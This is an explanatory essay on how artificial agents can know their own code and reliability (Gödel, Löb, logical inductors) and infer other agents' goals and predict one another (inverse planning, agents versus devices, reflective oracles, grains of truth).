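The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain how the proof works. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G, in the language of arithmetic, that is true exactly if the system can't prove G. He also showed that a consistent system can't prove G. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to carry out this reasoning about itself, so it can prove "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that it can't prove G. That statement is equivalent to G, so it would have proved G, which no consistent system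 can do.

Suppose a knowing machine knows that program e lists its knowledge and that everything it knows is true. Since it knows that 0 = 1 is false, it can conclude that program e will never list "0 = 1". This conclusion means that the machine's knowledge is consistent, and it can be stated in arithmetic because numbers can encode programs and sentences. By Gödel's theorem, the machine can know that its knowledge is consistent only if its knowledge is inconsistent, and then some of what it knows is false.

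Alexander gives a direct proof, which shows where each kind of self-knowledge is needed. Let D be the sentence "program e never lists D".

1. Because the machine knows its code, it knows that it knows D exactly if D is false.
2. If D were false, the machine would know D. But everything it knows is true, so D would be true. Therefore D is true.
3. The machine knows every premise of this argument, including that everything it knows is true, so it knows D.
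4. But if it knows D, program e lists D, which makes D false.

If a machine is truthful but doesn't know it, it can't reach step 3. An outsider who knows that the machine is truthful can see that D is true, but the machine can't prove D.

The machine's makers can't fix this by adding an axiom that the machine is consistent. The lecture notes give the example of ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. If we add the axiom that ZFC is consistent, we get a stronger system, which can't prove its own consistency either. The same happens if we add a consistency axiom for that system, and for each one after it. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, since an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

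### Truthfulness or code

A machine can have either kind of self-knowledge without the other. Timothy Carlson showed that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and also know that it has some code, without knowing which. Alexander (2014), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a truthful machine that knows exactly which code it has but doesn't know that it is truthful. What they know about their code differs in the order of the words:

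Carlson's machine: K(there is a program e that lists what I know)

Alexander's machine: there is a program e such that K(e lists what I know)

Carlson's machine is like a robot that knows it is one of the five in the row but not which one. It can't carry out the argument about D, because D mentions a particular program, and the machine doesn't know whether that program is its own. Reinhardt had conjectured that such a machine was possible. Ruling out subtler contradictions was much harder, and Carlson needed deep results about ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity.

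Alexander's construction is easier to follow:

1. For any number n, write down axioms for logic, arithmetic and how knowledge spreads by inference, together with the claim "I know A exactly if program n lists A". Add that the machine knows all of these axioms, but leave out the claim that everything it knows is true.
2. Some program lists everything that follows from these axioms. Call its number f(n). A single mechanical procedure can calculate f(n) from n.
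3. For most values of n, the claim about the code is false. If program 17 lists nothing at all, a machine built from the axioms for 17 is wrong about itself, because program f(17) lists a great deal.
4. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for some n, program n and program f(n) list exactly the same things. Build the machine from the axioms for that n, and its claim about its code is true.

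Kleene's theorem relies on the same trick as a quine. A program n can reconstruct its own text, apply the procedure f to it, and then do whatever the resulting program, f(n), does.

The finished machine's axioms are all true, and true axioms have only true consequences, so everything it knows is true. Its makers can follow this argument, but the machine can't prove the conclusion.

The makers of Alexander's machine put the right number for its code into the axioms, so the machine doesn't learn its code as the gauguine does. The construction therefore shows that this kind of self-knowledge is consistent, but not how an agent could acquire it.

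Some philosophers would object that only truths can be knowledge, so anything that knows should know that what it knows is true. Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, answers with a distinction Gödel drew in a 1951 lecture. A mathematician might become convinced that her mathematics is sound for reasons outside mathematics, such as its long record of success, while admitting that she can't prove it. Alexander also refuses to call his machine a "believing machine", because that would suggest that it might assert something false, and we know that it never does. His reply is reasonable, but the assurance that the machine is truthful has to come from people who examined how it was built, because a new agent that started with the same axioms couldn't prove this about itself.

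If machines can know one another's codes, some of them can also vouch for others. Alexander describes infinite collections in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine but knows the truthfulness only of those below it in a ranking. Every downward path through the ranking has to end. If a path could go down forever, no such collection could exist, provided that the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals. (Alexander later used ordinals to define a measure of intelligence for machines of this kind.)

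### Löb's theorem

An agent might settle for less than a proof that all its knowledge is true. It could ask about one sentence at a time whether a proof of that sentence would guarantee its truth. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic can establish this only for sentences that it can already prove:

If a system proves "if I can prove A, then A is true", then it proves A.

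*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If Peano arithmetic could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if Peano arithmetic can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is false, Peano arithmetic would then have proved something false.

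The lecture notes compare Löb's proof to a trick argument for the existence of Santa Claus. The argument uses the sentence S, which is "if S is true, Santa Claus is real". Suppose that S is true. Then what S states holds, so Santa Claus is real. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus is real, which is exactly what S states. So S is true, and Santa Claus is real. Löb replaced "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can express. In his version, S is a sentence equivalent to "if I can prove S, then A".

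1. If the system can prove S, it can also prove that it can prove S, and by combining these two results it can prove A. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if I can prove S, then I can prove A".
2. By assumption, the system proves "if I can prove A, then A".
3. Together these give "if I can prove S, then A", which is equivalent to S. So the system has proved S.
4. It can therefore prove that it can prove S, and from this and the result of step 3 it proves A.

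If A is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's second theorem again. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" either. Since the system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, that sentence is equivalent to "this system never proves 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent.

Löb's theorem matters when an agent replaces itself with a new version. Suppose a robot designs a better program that will lift a load only after proving that the lift is safe. Before installing it, the robot wants to prove that any lift the new program proves safe really is safe. If the new program uses the same axioms, the theorem allows this only for lifts that the robot could prove safe itself, so the robot would have to work out those proofs in advance. It could give the new program weaker axioms, but then each generation would prove less than the one before.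 LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The same problem affects how an agent could use its own earlier results. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the theorem as showing that a proof system can't show that its own proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove the statement. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't generally help, because Critch proves a version of the theorem for systems with such a limit.

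*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several common logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes weaker ones that avoid the contradiction. Alexander cites a 1980 result by Thomason showing that belief alone is enough to cause it. If sentences can refer to themselves, an agent with ordinary powers of inference that believes all its beliefs are true ends up believing everything, even if its beliefs were not all true to begin with.

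### From proofs to probabilities

The gauguine assigns probabilities, as would most agents that have to act in the real world, and never proves anything about itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

A system can be certain of "if I give A a probability of at least 99 per cent, then A is true" without being certain of A, so this probabilistic version of the theorem fails. Suppose A is "0 = 1" and the system knows it gives A almost no probability. It then knows that the "if" part is false, so it accepts the conditional without accepting that 0 = 1. A theorem prover can't do the same, because it can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

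A system of this kind needs accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. An early proposal showed that suitable probabilities exist, but its announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, said the obstacle would remain until someone found a computable version and showed how a self-modifying agent would use it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later described a system, called a logical inductor, that a computer can in principle run.

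Each day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences while a slow theorem prover works in the background. The probabilities act as prices for bets that pay one dollar if the sentence is true. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the system kept giving low probabilities to a recognisable series of theorems, a trader could get rich by buying those bets, so over time the system has to learn the pattern, and it can do so long before the theorem prover reaches the individual theorems.

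*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a logical inductor learns its own current probabilities to within a margin that shrinks over time. It also handles sentences like D. Suppose a friend with a perfect brain scanner asks you how likely it is that "at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent". If you become sure that the claim is true, you make it false, and if you become sure that it is false, you make it true. The stable response is to stay so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side the scanner will find you on. A logical inductor's probability for such a sentence likewise approaches the threshold in the sentence.

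A logical inductor also comes to trust its theorem prover to a limited extent. If the prover is consistent, the inductor learns to assign a probability near zero to the prover reaching a contradiction within any number of steps that a program can specify. This doesn't prove that the prover is consistent, but it would be enough for an agent that only needed to rely on the prover for a limited time.

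Something similar holds for a logical inductor's trust in its own later beliefs. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, if it is given that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 95 per cent, it assigns that sentence at least 95 per cent now, even if it currently finds the sentence unlikely without that information. This is only roughly true, because of the paradoxical sentences. Suppose a sentence says that its own future probability will be below 0.5. Given that this probability will be exactly 0.5, the inductor treats the sentence as almost certainly false. Given only that it will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns the sentence about 0.5. The theorem on self-trust therefore gives the inductor slightly imprecise information about its future probabilities instead of their exact values.

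So an agent can know its own program and be confident that it reasons well, if it doesn't demand certainty. Reinhardt's contradiction requires a machine that is never wrong, draws every consequence of what it knows, and has proof that it is never wrong. The robot in the row has none of these properties. It could read its source code, check its past predictions, and conclude that it is right 99 times in 100, and the argument about D would not apply to that conclusion.

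However, self-trust can be possible without being justified for a particular robot. The guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the limit, the bounds on how long that takes are poor, and the known method uses its resources inefficiently. Logical inductors also don't choose actions. Demski and colleagues consider agents that do, and sketch conditions under which such an agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. They assume that the world rewards agents only for what they do, regardless of how they think. For an agent that chooses each action separately, they first assume that its choices also fit together well. They admit that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and then try narrower assumptions.

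Even a perfect theorem prover would have to rely on probabilities to reason about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that any proof about an agent's surroundings assumes priors for its observations and a reliable memory. It concludes that such proofs are no more dependable than statistical estimates. The same applies when a robot reads its own source code, since it has to assume that the disk returned the right bits and that the file contains the program it is running.

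## How could it tell that something else is an agent, and what that agent wants?

The robot in the row can find its own arm because it has a record of the commands it has sent, but it has no such record for anything else it sees. Nico's program could identify other animate things only by the timing of their movements, and it could not represent a goal.

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can know that other people have minds. A robot can set aside whether others have experiences and treat the question as one about prediction, by looking for the parts of its input that it predicts better by assuming a goal than by assuming a mechanism.

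Suppose a dot on a grid takes five steps, and each one lies on the shortest path to a piece of food. Something that moves at random takes such a step with probability 0.25, and something that seeks food takes one with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is

P(steps | seeks food) / P(steps | moves at random) = (0.8 / 0.25)⁵ ≈ 336

If the robot started with odds of 1 to 100 that the dot seeks food, the odds are now about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77 per cent.

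A goal can easily explain the dot's steps better than random movement does, but so can a simple mechanism. If all five steps went east, they are about 2.6 times as probable under a mechanism that moves the dot east 97 per cent of the time as they are under the goal. The robot needs a case where the two explanations predict different directions. If the food moves to the north and the dot turns north, that step had a probability of 0.8 under the goal but perhaps 0.01 under the mechanism.

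### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this comparison to define agency. A "device" is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a system described by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can be described both ways, so the observer has to judge which description works better.

Their informal examples come from Dennett. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives a better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description of what it does.

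To make this exact, they average the probability that all the devices give to the observed behaviour, and call it M_d. The same average over agents is M_g. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

They tested the formula on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter could steer a triangle along any path. A device chose its move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. That makes twenty-four situations and over 200 trillion possible rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons. Both kinds could sometimes make a different move, and the calculation averaged over how often. The likelihoods they report give roughly these odds:

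| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
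| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there. The path that changes direction counts as the path of an agent only if agents can change their goals. Otherwise, the device explanation is much better. Neither explanation predicts the random path well, but the formula includes only those two.

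The program's makers helped it a good deal by telling it which thing on the grid to explain, what that thing could sense, and which four goals it might have. If "stay away from walls" had been one of those goals, the wall-follower would probably have looked more like an agent.

Trying to remove this help by considering every possible program, as in Solomonoff induction, creates another difficulty. A program can contain a general planner and a goal, so every agent is also a device. If the planner takes a thousand bits to write down, describing something as an agent rather than a device saves at most about a thousand bits, however long the observer watches. An ideal predictor might therefore never need a separate category for agents. It would still use the planner as a piece of program, much as Schmidhuber's compressor uses K. In a room with four other robots, it could write the planner once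 and add four goals.

Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for their computing time as well as their description length. But if agents aren't also penalized for the time they spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent, so they would also increase the penalty on goals. They accept that the boundary between agents and devices depends on the observer's prior, and they call their definition relative.

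### Working backwards from actions to goals

Once the robot treats a neighbour as an agent, it has to work out which goal the neighbour has. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people do this by running a planner in reverse:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The first term on the right comes from an ordinary planner. For each possible goal, the planner calculates how good each available move would be and gives better moves a higher probability. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the other agent chooses well: it nearly always takes the best move when β is high and moves at random when β is zero.

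Suppose a wall stands between a robot and two chargers, A and B, and the robot can go round the wall or through a gap in it. Going round takes two fewer steps than using the gap if the robot wants A, and two more if it wants B. With β equal to 1, a robot that wants A is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to go round as one that wants B. If the wall has no gap, the robot has to go round whichever charger it wants, so going round isn't evidence for either. The observer therefore has to consider what else the robot could have done.

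Baker and colleagues showed sixteen people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals, and paused each animation to ask how likely each goal was. In another experiment, sixteen people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at some earlier point. The table shows how closely four models matched the average judgements, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

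| Model | Judgements during the path | Judgements afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last model is a rule of thumb that doesn't use the alien's earlier moves, and it does almost as well as the best model. Most of the difference comes from a few animations in which the alien's latest move suited A and B equally. People still favoured A if the alien had earlier gone round the wall when it could have gone through a gap, and only a model that uses the whole path can reproduce this. The experiments are good evidence that people take earlier moves into account, but people could have used the simpler rule for most of the animations.

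The best setting for the chance of changing goals at each step also varied, from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second, though Baker and colleagues checked that this extra setting was not the reason the model fit. They had already told participants that the dot was an agent and where its goals were.

Goals can also involve other agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends the method to cases where one agent is trying to help or hinder another, such as one climbing a hill. The observer must then infer the climber's goal before it can infer the helper's.

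The maze model is a limited theory of mind because it assumes that the alien knows the whole maze. Suppose someone removes a charger while the neighbouring robot is behind a screen, and the neighbour then drives to the empty spot. An observer that assumes the neighbour knows everything has to conclude that it wanted to be at the empty spot. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs to infer the neighbour's belief along with its goal, and many combinations of the two can produce the same movement. Baker and colleagues sketch a model that does this, in which beliefs depend on what the other agent could see, but they did not test it in these experiments.

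### Changing the world and watching

A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a plug designed for the job, so an observer who looks only at results might decide that the rock wants to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this objection to the method of Orseau and colleagues in *Discovering Agents*, and add that the method has trouble with very simple systems. If a system only ever makes one choice between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

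Their own definition of an agent is, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

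0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it goes right. Now the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and give the mouse time to learn this. If it switches to going left, it was going right because of the cheese. It should also switch if they instead leave the original odds for the cheese unchanged and make the ice so slippery that it usually carries the mouse the wrong way.

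The same kind of experiment can separate what the mouse wants from the means it uses to get it. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means.

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, adds a requirement to the definition of an agent used so far, which is that the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this requirement under the name "functional agency", because it concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences. A thermostat doesn't meet it, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about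 the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reward, because the training process adapts, while the finished program generally doesn't once training has stopped. A new robot could therefore meet a neighbour that steers round obstacles and reaches its charger every time, and so fits the earlier definition, but fails the stricter one because the process that gave it this skill ended long ago.

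Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds all the agents in a system, and what each one values, if the observer can alter every relevant part of the system and the agents learn of each change and always respond in the best way available. A robot in a room could try a rough version by moving a charger and watching whether its neighbour follows it. But if the neighbour still drives to the old place, it might be a device, or it might be an agent that didn't notice the move or wanted something else there.

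### Goals or mistakes?

Real agents don't always respond in the best way available. Suppose the neighbour drives to its charger every evening but always stops for a minute in front of a red door. It might want to look at the door, or it might want only the charger and have a fault that makes it stop.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour can't settle questions like this, even with a preference for simple explanations. They describe an agent as a goal R and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour:

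behaviour = p(R)

The planner includes all of the agent's biases and faults as well as its skills. For any behaviour and any goal whatsoever, some planner connects the two, because a planner is allowed to ignore the goal and produce that behaviour regardless. All of the following explanations fit everything the neighbour does:

| What the neighbour wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To charge its battery | Well, except that red doors make it stop |
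| Nothing | It has no use for a goal and just produces these movements |
| To make exactly the movements it makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the movements it makes | It always picks what it wants least |
| To keep its battery from charging | As in the first row, but it pursues the opposite of whatever it wants |

Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the neighbour would do in every situation.

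In science, a preference for simple hypotheses usually rules out such absurd explanations, but here it favours them. Any goal and planner that fit the neighbour are enough to work out its behaviour, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanations in the middle three rows consist of the behaviour plus a few extra words, so they are close to that minimum. The explanation in the last row is only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it is the sensible one with the goal and the planner both reversed.

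Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify the size of every such error. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. As in Solomonoff induction, complexity also depends on the choice of programming language, so someone could invent a language with a one-symbol name for the sensible explanation.

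All five explanations predict the same movements, so an agent that only wants to predict its neighbour doesn't need to know which is right. But an agent that wants to help should repair whatever makes the neighbour stop at doors if the first explanation is right, and unplug the charger if the last one is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, without further assumptions, any action the helper takes could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

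The methods described earlier avoid the problem by assuming how agents plan. Baker and colleagues assume a planner that makes random errors, and Orseau and colleagues assume much the same, with a list of four possible goals. They would call the neighbour that wants nothing a device. The causal test can show that cheese matters to the mouse, but a mouse that hated cheese and always did the opposite of what it wanted would react to every change just as a mouse that loved cheese would. Kenton and colleagues exclude that possibility by assuming that agents pursue their goals.

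Reading the neighbour's program might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one other, unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets as if he has that hand, and Alice stays in. She would make the same move whether she wanted his money and thought he was probably bluffing, or liked him, wanted him to win and believed he had the better hand. If her program estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are good, she seems to want the money. But this works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, which again someone has to establish.

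### Using oneself as a model

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observing behaviour. For an agent that can plan, one such assumption could be that others plan as it does. McCarthy wanted to build this assumption into his robot child.

The robot could apply the assumption as follows:

1. Work out where the neighbour is and what it can see from there.
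2. Run its own planner from that position, once for each goal the neighbour might have.
3. Compare the results with what the neighbour does, and update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule.

This rules out the possibility that the neighbour does the opposite of what it wants, provided the robot's own planner doesn't work like that. But the neighbour could still want exactly the movements it makes, because the robot's planner would produce the same movements if it had that goal. So the robot also has to assume that the neighbour wants the kinds of things the robot itself might want, such as a full battery.

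The method has an advantage over assuming that everyone plans well, because it can predict mistakes that the robots share. If all five robots have a software fault that makes them stop at red doors, the robot's simulation of its neighbour will stop there too. The robot only has to run its own planner, so it doesn't need to know about the fault or have a description of the planner. But the planner must be able to work with another agent's goal. If training has mixed the robot's own goal into everything it does, as may happen in a program that simply reacts to its inputs, the robot can't replace that goal with its neighbour's.

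In psychology, simulation theory holds that people understand others in this way. Its main rival, theory-theory, holds that people form hypotheses about minds and test them, much as scientists do. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) recommends that machines combine the two. A machine with no evidence about another agent should start by using its own thinking to simulate that agent, at least if the two seem similar enough. It should then revise the simulation as it watches and interacts with the agent, building up models of types of agent and eventually of individuals. This is a plan for future systems, and Cuzzolin has not tested it.

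The evidence that human brains work like this is mixed. Much of the early enthusiasm for the idea came from mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Cuzzolin reports that experiments stimulating the brain areas containing these cells suggest that they help with telling one grip from another, but not with working out why someone is reaching for a cup.

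Few machines use the method either. In a review of the field, Cuzzolin finds that psychologists widely accept the principle but that it is unclear how far engineers have adopted it. Bayesian methods like inverse planning could start from a model of the self, but he found no papers that do this. Methods based on learning from reward use only the external effects of actions. The exceptions he lists include some models inspired by the brain and a robot controller called the Consequence Engine, which uses the same mechanism to predict the results of the robot's own actions and those of another agent. He also suggests that language models' ability to describe themselves might be a starting point.

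Using oneself as a model of another agent goes wrong when the two differ in a relevant way. Suppose our robot takes the wrong turning at one junction in a hundred and its neighbour does so at one in five. The neighbour wants to reach A, but at three junctions it turns towards A once and towards B twice, which will happen about one time in ten. If the robot thought A and B equally likely at first, it should now favour B by 4 to 1, but it favours B by 99 to 1 because it assumes that the neighbour errs as rarely as it does.

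Random errors like these tend to cancel out over a longer journey, but the effects of a consistent difference build up. If the neighbour has a scratched lens and never sees doors on its left, it will always choose the ones on its right, and our robot will become more and more certain that the neighbour dislikes the left. People are even harder to interpret, because they tire, forget and care about things that the robot may not be able to represent at all.

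So the robot has to judge which agents are similar enough to itself, and it can't rely on looks, because two robots of the same build may run different programs. It can notice when no goal on its list would have made it act as the neighbour did. But it can always keep assuming that the neighbour plans the way it does by adding a strange enough goal to the list, and it can't tell from behaviour alone whether the neighbour has unusual goals or a different planner.

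Cuzzolin suggests resolving ambiguity by looking for more evidence. If a friend is tapping on the table and you can't tell whether they are bored with you or worried about something, you can ask. The robot can't ask until it shares a language with its neighbour, but it can move the charger and see what happens. If the neighbour notices the experiment, though, it may respond to the robot instead of the charger.

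## How can agents predict each other when each is predicting the other?

A neighbour that notices the robot's experiments may start predicting the robot in turn. Suppose there are two chargers, A and B, and both robots must choose one at the same time. Our robot has data to pass on, so it wants to use the same charger as its neighbour, but the neighbour wants a charger to itself. If our robot expects the neighbour to go to A, it will go to A too. The neighbour can work this out, so it will go to B. But our robot can work that out as well and go to B, in which case the neighbour should go to A.

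To simulate its neighbour, our robot needs a model that includes the neighbour's model of our robot, which includes a model of the neighbour, and so on. If each robot tried to run the whole simulation, neither would finish.

Agents could stop after a few steps of reasoning about each other, which economists call level-k reasoning. A level-0 agent ignores the other, a level-1 agent makes the best reply to a level-0 agent, and so on. A level-3 agent can predict a level-2 agent correctly, but two level-3 agents will be wrong about each other, because each assumes the other is level-2. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues find a similar flaw in many learning methods that take the other agent's learning into account. These methods often assume that the other agent doesn't do the same.

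### Grain of truth

The robot doesn't have to simulate its neighbour if it can learn from experience to predict what the neighbour will do. Its prior needs a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true state of affairs more than zero probability. An agent with a grain of truth that updates by Bayes' rule will, with probability 1, come to predict the whole future as well as if it knew the true probabilities. This holds even if the world keeps changing, so the neighbour can be learning too.

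In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this to repeated games. They showed that if every player has a grain of truth about the others and always makes the best reply to its own beliefs, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In the charger game, the robots are in equilibrium when each picks a charger by tossing a fair coin.

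The condition is hard to meet. Suppose each robot considers three hypotheses about the other: that it always goes to A, that it always goes to B, or that it tosses a coin. Each robot updates these hypotheses and makes the best reply. But a robot that does this fits none of the three, because its choices depend on what it has seen. Adding our robot's actual strategy to the neighbour's list changes the neighbour's beliefs and may change its behaviour. Our robot's list may then lack the neighbour's new strategy, and adding it may change our robot's behaviour again. The robots need a list that already contains agents who reason with that same list.

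AIXI considers every program, but another AIXI needn't behave like any of them. No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence of As and Bs, because we could write a second program that runs the predictor and always does the opposite of what it predicts. The second program's behaviour would be computable, and the predictor would get it wrong every time. A predictor that can learn all computable behaviour, such as AIXI's, must therefore be uncomputable, and an agent that relies on it needn't be on a list of computable neighbours. Two AIXIs in the same room lack a grain of truth about each other, and nothing guarantees that either will learn to predict the other.

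(Strictly speaking, AIXI's hypotheses also include processes whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, by raising its estimates forever. Solomonoff's predictor is one of these. AIXI is not, because it has to compare the values of different actions, and the comparison can keep changing as the estimates rise.)

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can answer such questions only about programs that don't use it. Questions about programs that do use it require a stronger oracle, and questions about programs that use the stronger oracle require an even stronger one. Two agents that predicted each other this way would each need a stronger oracle than the other has.

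Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to the same oracle. It works as follows:

1. A machine submits a description of some machine, an input and a number p. It asks whether the described machine will output 1 with a probability greater than p.
2. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller.
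3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The third rule prevents a paradox. A machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the third rule permits the coin toss in that case.

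In the charger game, our robot can ask the oracle whether the neighbour will go to A with probability greater than one half, and the neighbour can ask the same about our robot. If the neighbour favoured A, our robot would go to A, but then the neighbour would go to B, contradicting the assumption. The same happens if the neighbour favours B. The oracle's answers can be consistent only if each robot goes to A half the time, and the oracle makes them do so by answering at random. Neither robot has to simulate the other, because the oracle's answers already reflect how both robots will act on them.

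Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used such an oracle to let agents like AIXI include each other in their priors. They replaced AIXI's hypotheses with all the environments that a machine with access to the oracle can produce. To pick its best action, an agent can ask the oracle to compare expected rewards. If two actions are equally good, a random answer does no harm. The agent can therefore run on a machine with the oracle, and each agent's hypotheses include a room containing several such agents. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that each agent has a grain of truth even if the others are just as powerful.

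They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program could print a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right one, although there is no general way to tell when it has settled.

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules of their game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth and colleagues extend the solution to agents that don't know the rules. An agent that always does what currently looks best may never try the action that would correct a mistaken belief about the rules. Their agents therefore use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. They prove that these agents also have a grain of truth about one another and that their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

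### Hypotheses about a universe that includes the agent

Leike's agents can predict each other, but their hypotheses describe only the environment, not the agent that is doing the predicting. Meulemans and colleagues replace them with hypotheses about a whole universe. Like joint AIXI's hypotheses, these cover the agent's actions as well as its inputs. The agent updates its beliefs twice at each step:

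after acting: new weight ∝ old weight × P(action | universe, history)

after observing: new weight ∝ old weight × P(input | universe, history, action)

The first update makes the agent's own action evidence about its universe, including what the neighbour will do. Suppose our robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses: that the neighbour runs the same program in the same situation, or that it chooses between A and B by tossing a coin. If our robot's own choice fits both hypotheses equally well, then given that it goes to A, the probability that the neighbour also goes to A is

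0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The same holds for B. The robot can also learn about itself by watching its neighbour. If the neighbour stops at a red door that our robot hasn't reached yet, our robot should think it more likely that it will stop there too. Self-AIXI can't make either inference, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment.

The agent plans by working out what to expect given that it takes each action. It must therefore never give any available action a probability of zero, because a probability conditional on something impossible is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a grain of uncertainty.

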